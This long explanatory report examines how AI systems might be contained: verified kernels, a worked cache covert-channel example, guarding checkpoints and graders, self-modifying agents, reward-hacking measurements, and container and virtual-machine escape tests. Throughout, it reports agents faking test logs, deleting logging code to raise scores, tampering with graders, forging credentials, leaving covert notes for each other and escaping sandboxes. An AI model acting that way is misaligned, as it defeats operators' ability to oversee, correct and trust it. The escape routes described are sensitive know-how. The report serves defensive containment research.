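Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues seem to have become more careful about the scope of their claim. The abstract of their 2016 preprint, *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, calls containment impossible in principle, and the journal version changes "containment" to "total containment". The revised claim is defensible, at least if "total" means a perfect verdict on every possible program.

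### What the seL4 proofs establish

The best-known verified software of this kind is seL4, a microkernel (a minimal operating-system kernel). It divides memory and processor time among programs and passes messages between them, while drivers and file systems run outside it with fewer privileges.

*seL4*, the paper on the original proof, reports a machine-checked verification that the C code does only what its abstract specification allows, a property called functional correctness. According to the seL4 project, this rules out whole classes of programming error, including buffer overflows, memory leaks and null pointer dereferences. Some of the critical flaws that researchers keep finding in sandboxes and virtual machines are errors of these kinds. The project also warns that not every property has been proved for every platform and configuration, so an operator has to check what has been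 proved for the version in use.

A kernel could be functionally correct and still fail at confinement, because its specification might allow leaks. A further proof dealt with information flow. Slides from NICTA (2013), the Australian research institute, describe it as the first theorem of intransitive noninterference for a general-purpose kernel, covering the kernel's 8,830 lines of C. "Intransitive" refers to policies like the one for Rushby's encryption device, where information may leave only through a chosen component. The theorem is a much stronger result than a proof about a design because it applies to code that people actually run.

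The 2013 theorem also has conditions. The operators must configure the kernel in a specified way and fix the channels between partitions, the separated areas in which programs run. No device may send interrupts, the signals by which hardware asks for the processor's attention. Direct memory access (DMA), which lets devices read and write memory without going through the processor, must be off. NICTA calls such restrictions common for high-assurance systems, but GPUs normally rely on DMA to move data, so the theorem does not describe the sort of machine that trains a large model.

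seL4's proofs also assume that the hardware is correct. The original proof assumed the same of the compiler, assembly code and boot code. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* explains that, on some architectures, an automatic tool now checks the compiled program, so users no longer have to trust the compiler. They still have to trust the boot code, the handwritten assembly, and the code that manages the caches and the translation lookaside buffer (TLB), a small store of recent address translations. Engineers have reviewed these parts thoroughly by hand. A certificate based on the proofs would rest on the same assumptions.

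The information-flow proof covers all storage channels within the kernel but not timing channels. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* lists preventing timing channels as work in progress, along with a verified version for multicore processors and a formal model of the TLB. Preventing timing channels is difficult partly because of the hardware. To stop one program's activity from affecting the speed of the next, the kernel has to clear whatever the first program left in the processor, and some processors have no instructions for clearing all of it.

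At present, a verified kernel seems better suited to a small device on the boundary than to the computers that run the model. It could, for instance, separate the half of a package proxy that faces the agent from the half that faces the internet. The proxy software would still need its own verification, because the kernel would deliver any message the policy allowed, including a malicious one.

### A leak through a shared cache

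Suppose a verified kernel runs the coding agent and an outside program on the same processor core. They share no memory and have no means of sending each other messages, and every condition of the proof holds. But they take turns on the core and share its cache. If the agent uses a lot of memory during its turn, it pushes the outside program's data out of the cache, so the program's next reads are slower than if the agent had used little.

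Suppose the outside program reads the number 7 whether or not the agent issues commands. A model that records only values gives the same output in both cases, so noninterference holds. A model that also recorded time might give "7 after 90 microseconds" in one case and "7 after 40 microseconds" in the other, and the same system would fail. Goguen and Meseguer assumed that their output function contained all the information the system gives its users, and did not try to describe what users learn in other ways. Physical effects such as heat are outside the model for the same reason.

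These figures are assumptions chosen for easy arithmetic. Each turn lasts 10 milliseconds, and the agent gets one turn every 20 milliseconds, or 50 a second. It signals one bit per turn by either using a lot of memory or not. If the outside program always reads the signal correctly, the channel carries 50 bits a second.

In practice, other activity would cause errors. If the outside program misreads each bit with probability *p*, independently and equally often in both directions, information theory gives the most that each signal can reliably carry:

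$$C = 1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

With errors 10% of the time, *C* is about 0.53 bits, and the channel carries about 27 bits a second. At that rate, a 256-bit encryption key would leak in about 10 seconds, while a terabyte of model weights would take roughly 9,500 years.

More noise slows the leak but does not stop it. If the outside program is wrong 45% of the time, barely better than guessing, the rate falls to about 0.36 bits a second, and the key still gets out in about 12 minutes. Lampson made the general point in 1973 that, with a suitable encoding, the message gets through reliably however small the effect on the system's performance, as long as the effect is not zero.

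The operators could apply his remedy of enforcement by clearing the cache after every turn and making each switch between programs take the same time, though this would slow the system somewhat. Separate cores and caches, as in the Guillotine design, would remove this channel without any clearing. Taking accurate clocks away from the outside program might also help. Lipner considered giving each program a virtual clock that depended only on its own activity, but it was unclear whether this could work, because users can also sense time from outside the system.

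The less demanding remedy is to limit the rate. If the kernel made each turn last a full second, the channel with 10% errors would carry only about 0.27 bits a second, and the key would take 16 minutes, but other programs on the core would have to wait a second for their turn. This figure is based on one bit per turn, and each turn would carry two if the outside program could reliably tell four degrees of slowness apart. The calculation applies only to this cache, so the operators would need to repeat it for every other piece of hardware the two programs share.

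## How can an AI system be kept from changing itself?

Even an isolation barrier with no leaks would not stop a program from rewriting the files on its own side. Preventing that requires separate controls on write access, which differ for each part of the system.

### What a system could alter

Operators can keep the coding agent's running code, including its control loop, in read-only storage, where the operating system blocks all writes. The agent could still copy this program into its workspace, edit the copy and run it. Operators should therefore attach permissions, such as the right to call the package proxy, to the original program rather than to everything that runs on the machine, so that the edited copy has none of them.

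A model's weights normally sit on a different machine from the agent's tools, and a finished model doesn't need to change them. The remaining danger is that a server loads an altered checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights. Operators can guard against this with a hash, a short fingerprint of the file that changes if any number in the file does. They record the hash when they approve the checkpoint and sign the record with a secret key. Before loading a checkpoint, the server computes the hash again and refuses any file that doesn't match. Guillotine, a design by Mickens and colleagues, also uses attestation, in which the control terminal verifies that the hardware and hypervisor are genuine before sending them the model. People would also inspect the hardware regularly, in case a model had persuaded a technician to add more.

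A machine that loads software by name can be given a substitute, so it should check the hash. In its August 2026 technical report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI describes an agent that got an internal package server to store the agent's own container image (the packaged contents of a container) under the name of a trusted one. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine ran it. A machine that requested the trusted image by its hash should have rejected the substitute. Signatures work only while the signing key stays secret. In the same incident, agents obtained the key that the server used to sign administrators' credentials and forged a credential with it. The key used to approve checkpoints should therefore be kept on hardware that no agent can reach.

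Tools and memory are harder to freeze, because changing them is often useful. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-agent, which rewrites its own tools while it works on a task. Operators who want this can discard the changes at the end of the run and install a new tool permanently only after a review. They also have to clear whatever the run leaves in shared services. On 19 July 2026, agents running a different OpenAI model found key material and code that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the package server's storage, and used them to regain administrator access.

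A system that controlled its grader could give itself any score. Researchers call this kind of tampering wireheading. In late 2025, *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) noted that wireheading had a large theoretical literature but few demonstrations. OpenAI's report describes models that sometimes tried to hide their cheating from automated graders by putting malicious code into the evaluator's container, or by erasing or falsifying records of their work. None of the observed attempts to tamper with records changed the logs that OpenAI's graders and monitors read. The usual barrier is to run the grader on a separate machine, which treats the finished work as untrusted data and returns only a score. The agent should be unable to read or change the reference answers.

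Training data can pass a habit from one model to the next even when nobody tampers with it. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) recounts OpenAI's explanation of why several versions of ChatGPT became fixated on goblins. The company had built a scorer to encourage a "nerdy" personality, and it unintentionally gave higher scores to answers that mentioned mischievous creatures. Models learned to mention them, and OpenAI then trained new models on those models' outputs. Operators can label every item of training data with its origin and store model-written text separately until someone has filtered and sampled it. But a filter for malicious content would have missed the references to goblins, so reviewers would also need to look for harmless-seeming patterns that are becoming more common.

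An agent working on its successor may need to write the code that the operators want to protect. In this case, the barrier is independent review, followed by approval from two people before the code merges. Anthropic estimates that its automated reviewer catches a third of bugs. Two reviewers with that rate would together still miss 44% if their errors were independent, and probably more if both were copies of the model that wrote the code. Requiring approval from two people mainly protects against one who is careless, dishonest or under a model's influence. Reviewers should look hardest at changes to tests, permissions and monitoring, because a patch can weaken these without visibly changing what the program does.

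### Self-change by proof

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) proposes a hypothetical program that may rewrite any part of its own software, but only after it has proved that the rewrite is useful. Schmidhuber named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, whose self-referential formulas inspired the design.

The initial program has two parts. One interacts with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other searches for proofs, starting from axioms that describe the hardware, the environment, the program's own code and a utility function *u*. Typically, *u* is the machine's expected total reward over the rest of its life. The searcher can add a line to a proof only by taking an axiom, applying a rule of inference or recording an observed fact about the machine's own state, so it cannot insert a theorem that doesn't follow from these.

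The searcher also generates candidate rewrites. One of them runs only when the searcher has proved a "target theorem" about it, which in simplified form is

$$u(\text{switch to the rewrite at time } t) > u(\text{keep the current program at time } t)$$

Suppose the machine has a million steps left to run and will spend half of them on one subroutine. A candidate rewrite takes 1,000 steps to install and doubles the subroutine's speed, which saves about 250,000 steps. The searcher only has to prove which choice has the higher utility, without calculating either utility exactly, and with such a big gap that may be easy.

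The right-hand side of the inequality includes every better rewrite the machine might find if it kept searching, so under Schmidhuber's optimality theorem, any rewrite the machine adopts is worth more than waiting for an alternative. If waiting were worth more, the inequality would be false, and the machine should not be able to prove it. The theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent. Consistent axioms can still be wrong about the world, so the result holds in practice only if they are also true of the real machine and its surroundings.

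Schmidhuber acknowledges that the machine has to ignore improvements whose benefit it cannot prove. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic has true statements it cannot prove, and one can construct environments and utility functions for which the machine never proves a target theorem. A realistic machine would also run out of time or memory for many proofs. Schmidhuber argues that Rice's theorem does not restrict the machine to trivial improvements, because the theorem concerns infinite classes of programs and inputs, whereas a real machine deals with a limited number of events in a limited life.

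The proof requirement is a weaker form of containment than it looks, because the machine must prove that a rewrite is useful, not that it is safe. If *u* counted only reward, and the axioms implied that taking over the source of the reward would increase it, the machine could prove that a rewrite to do so was useful. Operators would have to build every limit they cared about into *u* or the hardware. An approved rewrite can even replace the proof searcher, so the requirement survives only if keeping it is useful according to *u*. The requirement does give some protection against a change of goals, since the machine uses its current utility function to judge each rewrite, including one that would alter *u*.

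### Self-change by test score

Nobody has a practical way to prove that most changes to a modern AI agent are improvements. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding a tool to a coding agent. Whether the tool helps depends on the task and on how developers trained the underlying model. The paper's system tests each change instead of trying to prove that it helps.

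The system starts with one simple coding agent, which has a language model, a command line and a file editor. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. The chosen agent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into its code, creating a new version. That version attempts 10 programming tasks, then more if it does well. It joins the archive as long as it still runs and can edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. Keeping weaker versions was useful, because the line that led to the best agent included two drops in performance.

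After 80 rounds, the system solved 50.0% of tasks on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, up from 20.0%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, its score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. It had made file editing more precise, for example, and added a step in which the agent tries a task several times and picks the best result. The gains did not depend on the model. When Zhang and colleagues replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the evolved code solved 59.5% of the SWE-bench tasks and the starting code 19.0%. When one fixed agent made all the changes, progress soon levelled off, which suggests that the evolving agents had become better at improving agents.

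Each agent ran in a sandbox with a time limit and limited network access, and could not modify the host machine. The weights were frozen, and the agents could not edit the procedure that selected parents and maintained the archive. Zhang and colleagues kept this procedure fixed to save computing, not as a safety measure, and suggest letting later versions change it. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), two other systems, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, already make the modification procedure itself editable.

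The Darwin Gödel Machine used automated tests to select which versions to keep, without a person approving each change. The researchers monitored the run and could trace every change through the archive. They found no evidence of malicious behaviour, but some agents gamed the researchers' measure.

*The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an account by Sakana AI, which built the system with university researchers, describes an agent that wrote a fake log of tests it had never run. The log became part of the agent's context, and the agent later treated its code as tested. Sakana AI counts this as a hack of the reward function. The paper describes it as a hallucination that tends to occur when the model's input is very long, which seems more accurate because the fake log misled the agent itself.

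The researchers then used the system to try to fix the problem. They inserted special markers into the log whenever an agent really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's ordinary text, the model had faked a tool call. Each agent attempted three programming tasks and received a score of up to 2 for avoiding fake calls. Over 150 rounds, one agent reached 1.67 legitimately. Another reached the perfect score after only two modifications in its lineage by removing the code that logged the markers, even though its instructions had told it not to change the markers.

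Zhang and colleagues hid the function that calculated the score, and report that gaming was more common when they left it visible. But the function relied on markers produced by code the agent could edit. Logging tool calls from outside the agent would have prevented it from gaming the score this way. Sakana AI says that the archive let researchers catch the change quickly, which is a good reason to keep a complete history. A history would help much less if thousands of agents were making changes faster than people could read them.

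### How often models remove their limits

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, measured how often language models make unsafe changes when rewriting code. They started with a short program that asks a language model to improve other programs, then used the program to improve itself without changing the model's weights. To test for unsafe changes, they put a sandbox setting in the code that the model was rewriting and collected 10,000 independent rewrites from each of two models.

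A simple text search found that 0.42% of GPT-4's rewrites appeared to run code outside the sandbox (95% confidence interval 0.31% to 0.57%), compared with 0.12% for GPT-3.5 (0.07% to 0.21%). The rates were slightly higher with a warning in the code, at 0.46% for GPT-4 and 0.17% for GPT-3.5, but neither difference was statistically significant. The models' comments included reasons such as efficiency and nothing malicious.

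These rates are low per attempt, but self-improving systems make many attempts. At GPT-4's rate, the chance of at least one such rewrite reaches 50% after about 165 independent attempts. The experiment measured how often old models edited out a setting within their reach, so it is evidence for keeping that setting out of the editable code. It does not indicate how often a model could break a sandbox enforced from outside.

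Selection can make a rare violation common. Zelikman and colleagues also limited how many times a program could call the model. Most programs obeyed at first, but when nothing enforced the limit, those that ignored it performed better, so the system chose them as improvements. Selection can also favor the wrong programs when the grader is faulty, even if no program breaks a rule. In one task, the scoring code mishandled answers in an unexpected format and reported accuracy above 1,000%. Putting that grader on a separate machine would not have fixed the error, but a check that rejected scores above 100% would have caught it.

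More recent measurements mostly count cheating on tests, so they cannot be compared with the 2023 figures to show a trend. Rogero, who works at the research institute MIRI, collects several of these measurements. METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80% of its attempts at tasks from an early version of a benchmark called MirrorCode. In June 2026, Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had a model audit 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at another benchmark. The auditing model judged that 63% of the successful solutions came from finding a known answer. Finding an answer online is much less serious than disabling a sandbox, and these rates depend heavily on the tasks.

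Instructions still seem unreliable as a barrier. In a 2025 METR test, the rate of reward hacking was 80% with the original prompt, 70% with an instruction not to reward hack, and 95% with an instruction to use only methods that the task's designer had probably intended. Rogero cites conflicting studies on whether more capable models cheat more often, but finds that they cheat in more sophisticated ways.

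### How training carries behaviour between runs

Even when runs are isolated from one another, one run can affect later ones through training. Operators can delete a run's container and all its files, but the rewards it received will have changed the weights that later runs start from.

OpenAI's report gives an example from the training of the models in the Hugging Face incident. An agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, though it could compare its program's outputs with the original's. It exploited a flaw in the set-up to reach the original and copied it into its submission. The copy earned a reward, which reinforced the behaviour. In another task, the agent had to give a social-media post a particular time, but the interface had no function for setting one. The agent gained full control of its machine, changed the time and again earned a reward. The interface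 offered no permitted way to succeed, so the reward could only reinforce going outside it.

A simplified calculation shows how quickly this can spread. Suppose that an agent cheats in 1% of its attempts at a task. Cheating always earns the reward, honest work earns it 20% of the time, and each round of training changes the share of each behaviour in proportion to its average reward. If *p*<sub>0</sub> is the starting share of cheating, *c* its average reward and *h* the average reward for honest work, then the share *p*<sub>n</sub> after *n* rounds satisfies

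$$\frac{p_n}{1-p_n} = \left(\frac{c}{h}\right)^n \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}$$

With *c* = 1 and *h* = 0.2, the agent cheats in about 56% of its attempts after three rounds. If the grader catches half of the cheating and gives it no reward, *c* falls to 0.5, and cheating still reaches about 50% after five rounds. Cheating declines only if the grader catches more than 80% of it. On an impossible task, honest work never earns a reward, so any cheating that gets past the grader will spread. Real training is less regular, but the calculation suggests that removing impossible tasks could help as much as improving the grader.

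OpenAI reviewed the models' written reasoning from past runs and found trends in the same direction. Cheating became more common over the training runs that contributed to the incident. Attempts to probe infrastructure outside the task also increased during one of the runs used to train the model mainly responsible. In one such run, unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant overall, but serious cases, such as sharing data they were not meant to share, rose sharply.

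The evidence about the message board is less direct. In May 2026, agents began leaving notes for one another on the package server, which OpenAI had never intended for communication. The internal research model trained while this board and unintended internet access existed. OpenAI rebuilt the server in early July, and agents running that model then found a different way to leave notes on it. The report establishes this sequence and that training had rewarded improvised communication in some cases.

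OpenAI is more cautious about the cause, saying that the reinforcement "likely" made the idea of using the server as a message board more evident to the model. It believes the habit began when models generalised from training with an official collaboration tool, which rewards working with other agents. Rogero writes more firmly that OpenAI trained its models while they were hacking its systems and so reinforced "cooperative exploit-seeking".

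The agents might have invented the second board without having experienced the first. The agents in May had no earlier board on that server to copy. OpenAI had also trained the research model to be persistent and then gave it tasks that may have been impossible. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and these 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. A persistent agent with an unsolvable task and a shared server might well try leaving a note. Researchers could separate these explanations by training two copies of the model, one of them without the runs that used the board, and comparing how often each copy made a new one. OpenAI relied on reviewing past runs, which can show that a behaviour increased but cannot isolate the reason.

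Operators can still put a barrier between a run and the weights without settling the cause, by holding back each attempt until a monitor has checked it and excluding from training any that broke the rules. This is difficult when the rules are unclear, and OpenAI notes that developers sometimes want a model to find a shortcut. Monitoring can also make cheating harder to detect. In research that Rogero cites, models still cheated but learned to keep their intentions out of their written reasoning after developers made the monitor part of the training signal. Filtering out flagged attempts might create a milder pressure to hide cheating, because cheating that the monitor misses still earns a reward.

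Another approach, inoculation prompting, is meant to limit what a model learns from cheating in training, known as reward hacking. Anthropic found that models which learned to reward hack also became more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. These wider effects were smaller when the training prompt explicitly allowed reward hacking, perhaps because the model was no longer learning to disobey. The method doesn't stop the reward hacking itself, and later work has found gaps in it. Researchers also don't fully understand why it works.

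If a model has already trained during a breach, its checkpoints are as suspect as a compromised machine. In early July, OpenAI rebuilt the package server and resumed its cyber evaluations the next day, without withdrawing the research model. It stopped all training and use of that model and its derivatives only after the Hugging Face intrusion, when it also moved the checkpoints to restricted storage and deleted the available copies elsewhere. A company could instead go back to the last checkpoint from before the breach, if its records show which runs contributed to each one. The first note on the message board dates from 12 May, and OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion on 20 July, so returning to a checkpoint from before the note could have meant discarding up to ten weeks of training.

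## How well do containers and virtual machines hold?

Read-only files, separate graders and locked checkpoints work only while the agent stays inside its sandbox. An agent that takes over the host, the machine its sandbox runs on, can usually switch off any control the host enforces. How hard the host is to take over depends on the code between it and the agent.

To open a file or send data, a program must make a request, called a system call, to a kernel. Sandboxes differ mainly in what handles these requests. The table draws on a comparison in AI Engineer's *Sandboxes and Execution Isolation*.

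| Sandbox | Code between the agent and the host | What a flaw in that code would expose |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary container | The host's own kernel, and the software that sets up the container | The host and every other container on it |
| Container with system-call filtering | The same kernel, with some system calls blocked | The same, if the flaw is in a call that the filter allows |
| Container with a user-space kernel (gVisor) | An ordinary program that handles most system calls, then the host's kernel | At first only that program's limited powers, and the host if there is a further flaw |
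| Full virtual machine (QEMU/KVM) | QEMU, which imitates the hardware devices, and KVM, the part of the host's kernel that runs virtual machines | In QEMU, whatever the host lets QEMU do; in KVM, the whole host |
| Minimal virtual machine (Firecracker) | A much smaller program in place of QEMU, and KVM | The same as for a full virtual machine, but with less code in which to find a flaw |

Much open-source agent software runs in ordinary containers, usually Docker's, because they are fast and compatible. According to *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026), large cloud providers typically use gVisor or minimal virtual machines instead. An ordinary container can fail even if the kernel has no flaws. If operators give it access to the background service that manages containers, the agent can use that service to open the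 host's files. Something similar happened during a hacking exercise in 2024, when OpenAI's o1 model found such a service exposed by mistake and used it to start containers and read protected files.

Filtering system calls helps, but seccomp, the usual Linux filter, is crude. It can check a call's number and simple arguments, but it cannot look up the file name that a call refers to. This means it can block opening files in general but not opening one particular file. It also has to allow the many different calls that a coding agent needs to compile programs and install packages.

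gVisor handles most calls itself and passes only a restricted set of requests to the host's kernel. Not all Linux software works with it. It can also have flaws of its own, and Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026), in *Airlock*, cite earlier work that found some in its networking code.

To escape, an agent that has taken over a virtual machine's own kernel still has to attack KVM or the software that imitates the disks, network cards and screen. That software contains a lot of code. *From Hypervisor to Container* (2026) describes an automated testing tool that found 35 previously unknown flaws in QEMU and VirtualBox, two widely used virtual machine programs. Firecracker, which Amazon Web Services announced in 2018, imitates far fewer devices, but it still relies on KVM, so a flaw in KVM could affect both Firecracker and QEMU.

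A separate physical computer removes the route from guest to host. Nagashima (2026), in *Coding Agents in KVM*, considers this a credible choice for anyone with spare hardware, but notes that it does not restrict network traffic or protect any passwords the agent has received. The sandboxes in the table don't do either of these things. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, whose guidance Marchand and colleagues cite, recommends a hypervisor as the minimum, with a container inside it to remove privileges the program doesn't need.

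### A benchmark of container escapes

Researchers at Oxford University and the UK AI Security Institute built SandboxEscapeBench to measure how often models can escape from containers with known weaknesses. In each of its 18 tasks, the agent has to read a file on the machine outside its container. Four tasks involve the software that manages groups of containers, eight involve the container's settings or the software that runs it, and six involve the kernel. The machine outside the container is itself a virtual machine, so an agent that escapes is still confined.

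The researchers told the agents that they were in a container and had to escape, but not which weakness had been planted. Each model initially made five attempts at each task, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) per attempt. The largest models easily escaped misconfigured containers that a security professional could defeat in under half an hour. On tasks of medium difficulty, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each succeeded 40% of the time (95% interval 26% to 56%), and neither solved any of the hardest tasks. Over the whole benchmark, GPT-5 succeeded in 50% of attempts, Opus 4.5 in 49% (or 56%, according to a later passage in the paper) and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 in 18%. Many attempts cost about a dollar.

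These results were out of date within two months, when Claude Mythos Preview solved every task at least once. Marchand and colleagues compare this with the 56% for Opus 4.5, but that figure is the share of attempts that succeeded, so the comparison exaggerates the improvement. Mythos Preview also had a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, 40 times the limit for Opus 4.5. It failed 14 times, so if it made five attempts at each task, its success rate was about 84%. In all 14 failures, the sandbox stopped responding, typically because the agent's own attack had crashed it. Marchand and colleagues count a crash as a failure because in real use it would attract attention and stop the agent.

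The researchers had deliberately introduced all of these weaknesses, which were publicly documented. A model is probably much less likely to escape from a fully patched and carefully configured container. However, even specialists find careful configuration difficult. While Marchand and colleagues were developing the benchmark, models found four unintended escape routes. Two of these routes used default login details that the researchers had left on the virtual machine outside the container.

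Few other benchmarks measure escape directly. The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) lists SandboxEscapeBench among six papers on escape and adversarial testing. One of the others, RedCode, tests whether models will run or write code known to be risky, so it measures their willingness to do so more than their ability to escape.

### The Trail of Bits test

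SandboxEscapeBench does not cover escapes from virtual machines. In *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents*, published in August 2026, a researcher at the security company Trail of Bits describes asking GPT 5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model, to break out of a QEMU/KVM virtual machine on his own computer and read a file on the host. The host ran Debian 12, an older version of Linux that still receives security updates. He told the agent it was in a hacking competition and let it do anything inside the virtual machine. The agent worked for hours with very little guidance, and he made the target harder after each success.

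About an hour into the first attempt, the host froze. The agent had found a kernel flaw made public a few weeks earlier. No public exploit (a program that takes advantage of a flaw) existed, so the agent had written its own. The exploit crashed the host before finishing, but the researcher counted this as an escape because he had no doubt the agent would have got it working.

He then updated the kernel to the latest version for Debian 12. This time the agent escaped by combining two flaws in a library that gives the virtual machine its network connection. One was publicly known. The library's developers had fixed the other without labelling it as a security problem, and Debian 12 still supplied a version with both flaws.

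For the final attempt, he built QEMU and the networking library from their newest source code and left out the QEMU features he didn't need. The agent worked for about 12 hours, gave up on several approaches and eventually escaped by combining four flaws, one in QEMU, one in the library and two in KVM. Three were zero-days when the agent found them. Linux developers had already fixed the fourth, but the fix had not reached Debian's kernel because nobody had recognised it as a security matter.

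The researcher also tried the agent on Firecracker. The agent crashed the host through kernel flaws that developers had already fixed, but it did not escape.

Trail of Bits concludes that an ordinary virtual machine is no longer enough to contain a capable agent, and Schneier (2026) agrees in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*. This is a sensible assumption when planning defences, but the test cannot establish the probability of escape. It used one machine and no fixed number of trials, and the researcher rebooted the computer whenever the agent crashed it. Under the rules of SandboxEscapeBench, the first crash would have counted as a failure, leaving two escapes.

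The agent also had the advantage of running on the host and connecting to the virtual machine from there, a setup the researcher chose because he expected crashes. This could have let it look up details, such as the exact versions of the host's software, that a confined agent would have to work out. It could even have cheated by reading the file directly, although the researcher notes that he could check the final exploit for this.

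The host's protections against certain processor flaws were off, but this probably made little difference, because the agent tried to use such flaws to read the host's memory and found the method too unreliable. Not having the newest kernel mattered more, since that kernel would have removed one of the four flaws the agent used in its final escape. The agent might have found a replacement, but nobody tested that.

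The Firecracker result is even harder to interpret because it comes from a single unsuccessful effort of unknown length. It suggests that Firecracker is a harder target, but the researcher thinks the agent might have escaped with more time.

Abdollahi and colleagues propose a design that would limit the damage after an escape. It moves the supervisor, the software that enforces the agent's permissions and keeps its logs, into its own virtual machine. The processor keeps that machine's memory private from both the agent's virtual machine and the host, so an agent that took over either one still could not rewrite the rules or read the passwords the supervisor holds. All the agent's network traffic and file access would go through the supervisor.

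The researchers built a prototype and measured its speed on a development board that approximates the intended hardware. Network throughput fell by 51 to 70%, which they expect to have little effect on typical agent tasks. The design still requires the processor, its firmware and the supervisor to be free of exploitable flaws. It also does not prevent harmful actions that the rules permit, such as writing a dangerous file to a folder the agent is allowed to use.

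### Escapes through trusted software

An agent can affect the host without breaking out of its sandbox. A coding agent writes files in its project folder, and programs outside the sandbox read them. If one of these programs runs code from those files, the agent's code runs with that program's permissions.

Researchers at the security company Pillar found seven sandbox escapes in four coding tools: Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. They presented them at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026) report in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* that in almost every case the agent only had to write something that trusted software would later run, load or treat as safe.

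In four of the cases, three in Cursor and one in Antigravity, the agent had permission to write project files that work like settings, and software outside the sandbox later acted on them. Programming tools read these files to learn how to build, test or run a project, and some of the files can start other programs. Letting tools act on these files was less risky when people wrote them and colleagues reviewed them.

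The other three cases had different causes. Codex let the agent run certain commands without approval because their names suggested they only read data, but with some options they could do much more. Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI let the agent reach a background service that could do things the sandbox stopped the agent from doing itself. Antigravity's sandbox on Apple computers allowed everything its designers had not specifically blocked, and they had missed some operating system features that could run code outside the sandbox.

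The vendors fixed five of the seven problems. Google accepted both Antigravity reports as valid but rated them lower because an attacker would need to trick a developer or get them to trust a malicious project. This reasoning makes sense for an outside attacker but is less convincing for an agent trying to get out, since the agent already has access to the project and doesn't have to trick anyone.

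Pillar has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells a product that monitors what happens to files written by agents, but the vendors' responses support its findings. The cases show that these routes existed but do not measure how often an agent would find one without help.

Similar weaknesses seem to be common. *BadVibes* (2026), a slide deck from Black Hat Asia, lists 26 flaws in 16 coding tools that let unauthorised commands run. Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, reports that another company, Novee, found critical flaws in coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. A stranger could exploit them by posting a single issue, such as a bug report, on a project's public page. Novee found the flaws in the vendors' own projects, which used the default settings.

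A stronger sandbox does not solve this problem, because the coding agent could stay inside its virtual machine and still write files that cause harm when a developer opens the project on an ordinary computer. In a column for SC Media, Pillar's co-founder Ziv Karliner argues that the security boundary has to include every system that receives, trusts or acts on an agent's output. At an AI laboratory, those systems include the training pipeline, whose servers need their own sandboxes.

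Cohen and colleagues recommend requiring approval before an agent changes any file that can start a program outside the sandbox. Where possible, programs that act on the agent's files should run under the same restrictions as the agent. The tools should also evaluate a command by its options and likely effects instead of its name.

### Reducing the risk

Removing unnecessary features leaves an agent with less code to attack. In the Trail of Bits test, the agent found a flaw in QEMU's display code but could not use it, because the virtual machine had no display. Nagashima's KVM-Agent, an open-source tool that sets up virtual machines for coding agents, leaves out shared folders and direct access to physical devices for the same reason. It keeps a shared clipboard, which makes logging in to online services easier but can expose whatever the user has copied on the host.

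Fast patching would probably have prevented the Trail of Bits agent's first crash and its escape through the networking library, at least in the form they took. Installing only official security updates would not have been enough, because some of the fixes weren't labeled as security fixes. An agent can read public fixes, work out which flaws they repair, and exploit those flaws on systems that haven't installed them yet. Trail of Bits therefore recommends a version of Linux that receives updates quickly, though this doesn't help against zero-days, which have no fix yet.

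Shorter runs give an agent less time to find a zero-day. In SandboxEscapeBench, success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the token limit, so each doubling of the limit raised them by a similar amount. A one-hour limit would probably have prevented the final Trail of Bits escape, which took much longer, but perhaps not the first crash. Short runs offer less protection when there are many of them, because small chances of escape add up, as they do with unsafe code rewrites. The risk would be higher still if each agent could continue from an earlier agent's notes.

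Starting every run in a fresh environment removes any notes stored in the old one and any software the agent altered there. But deleting a virtual machine does not cancel an access token the agent has copied elsewhere. Nagashima advises operators to revoke such tokens from a trusted computer after any suspected compromise.

A fresh virtual machine offers little protection if the agent has already altered the host. Crashes can be a useful warning sign, since failed attacks caused them in both SandboxEscapeBench and the Trail of Bits test. Operators should investigate an unexplained crash before restarting the agent, because an automatic restart might give it another attempt.

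## What does network hardening stop, and where has it failed?

An agent that breaks out of its virtual machine gains control of one more computer, and the network determines what it can reach from there. On 9 July 2026, an agent at OpenAI took over the virtual machine that ran its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet, but network controls blocked the connection. The agent then got out through the package proxy, which the same controls allowed it to contact.

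### Restricting what a machine can reach

Network hardening usually starts with a firewall that blocks every outgoing connection unless a rule permits it, so operators don't have to predict which addresses an agent might try. This stops ordinary downloads and uploads, as long as all traffic passes through the firewall. OpenAI's plan for its research network lists several ways around the firewall, including shared services, cloud infrastructure and private links to other systems.

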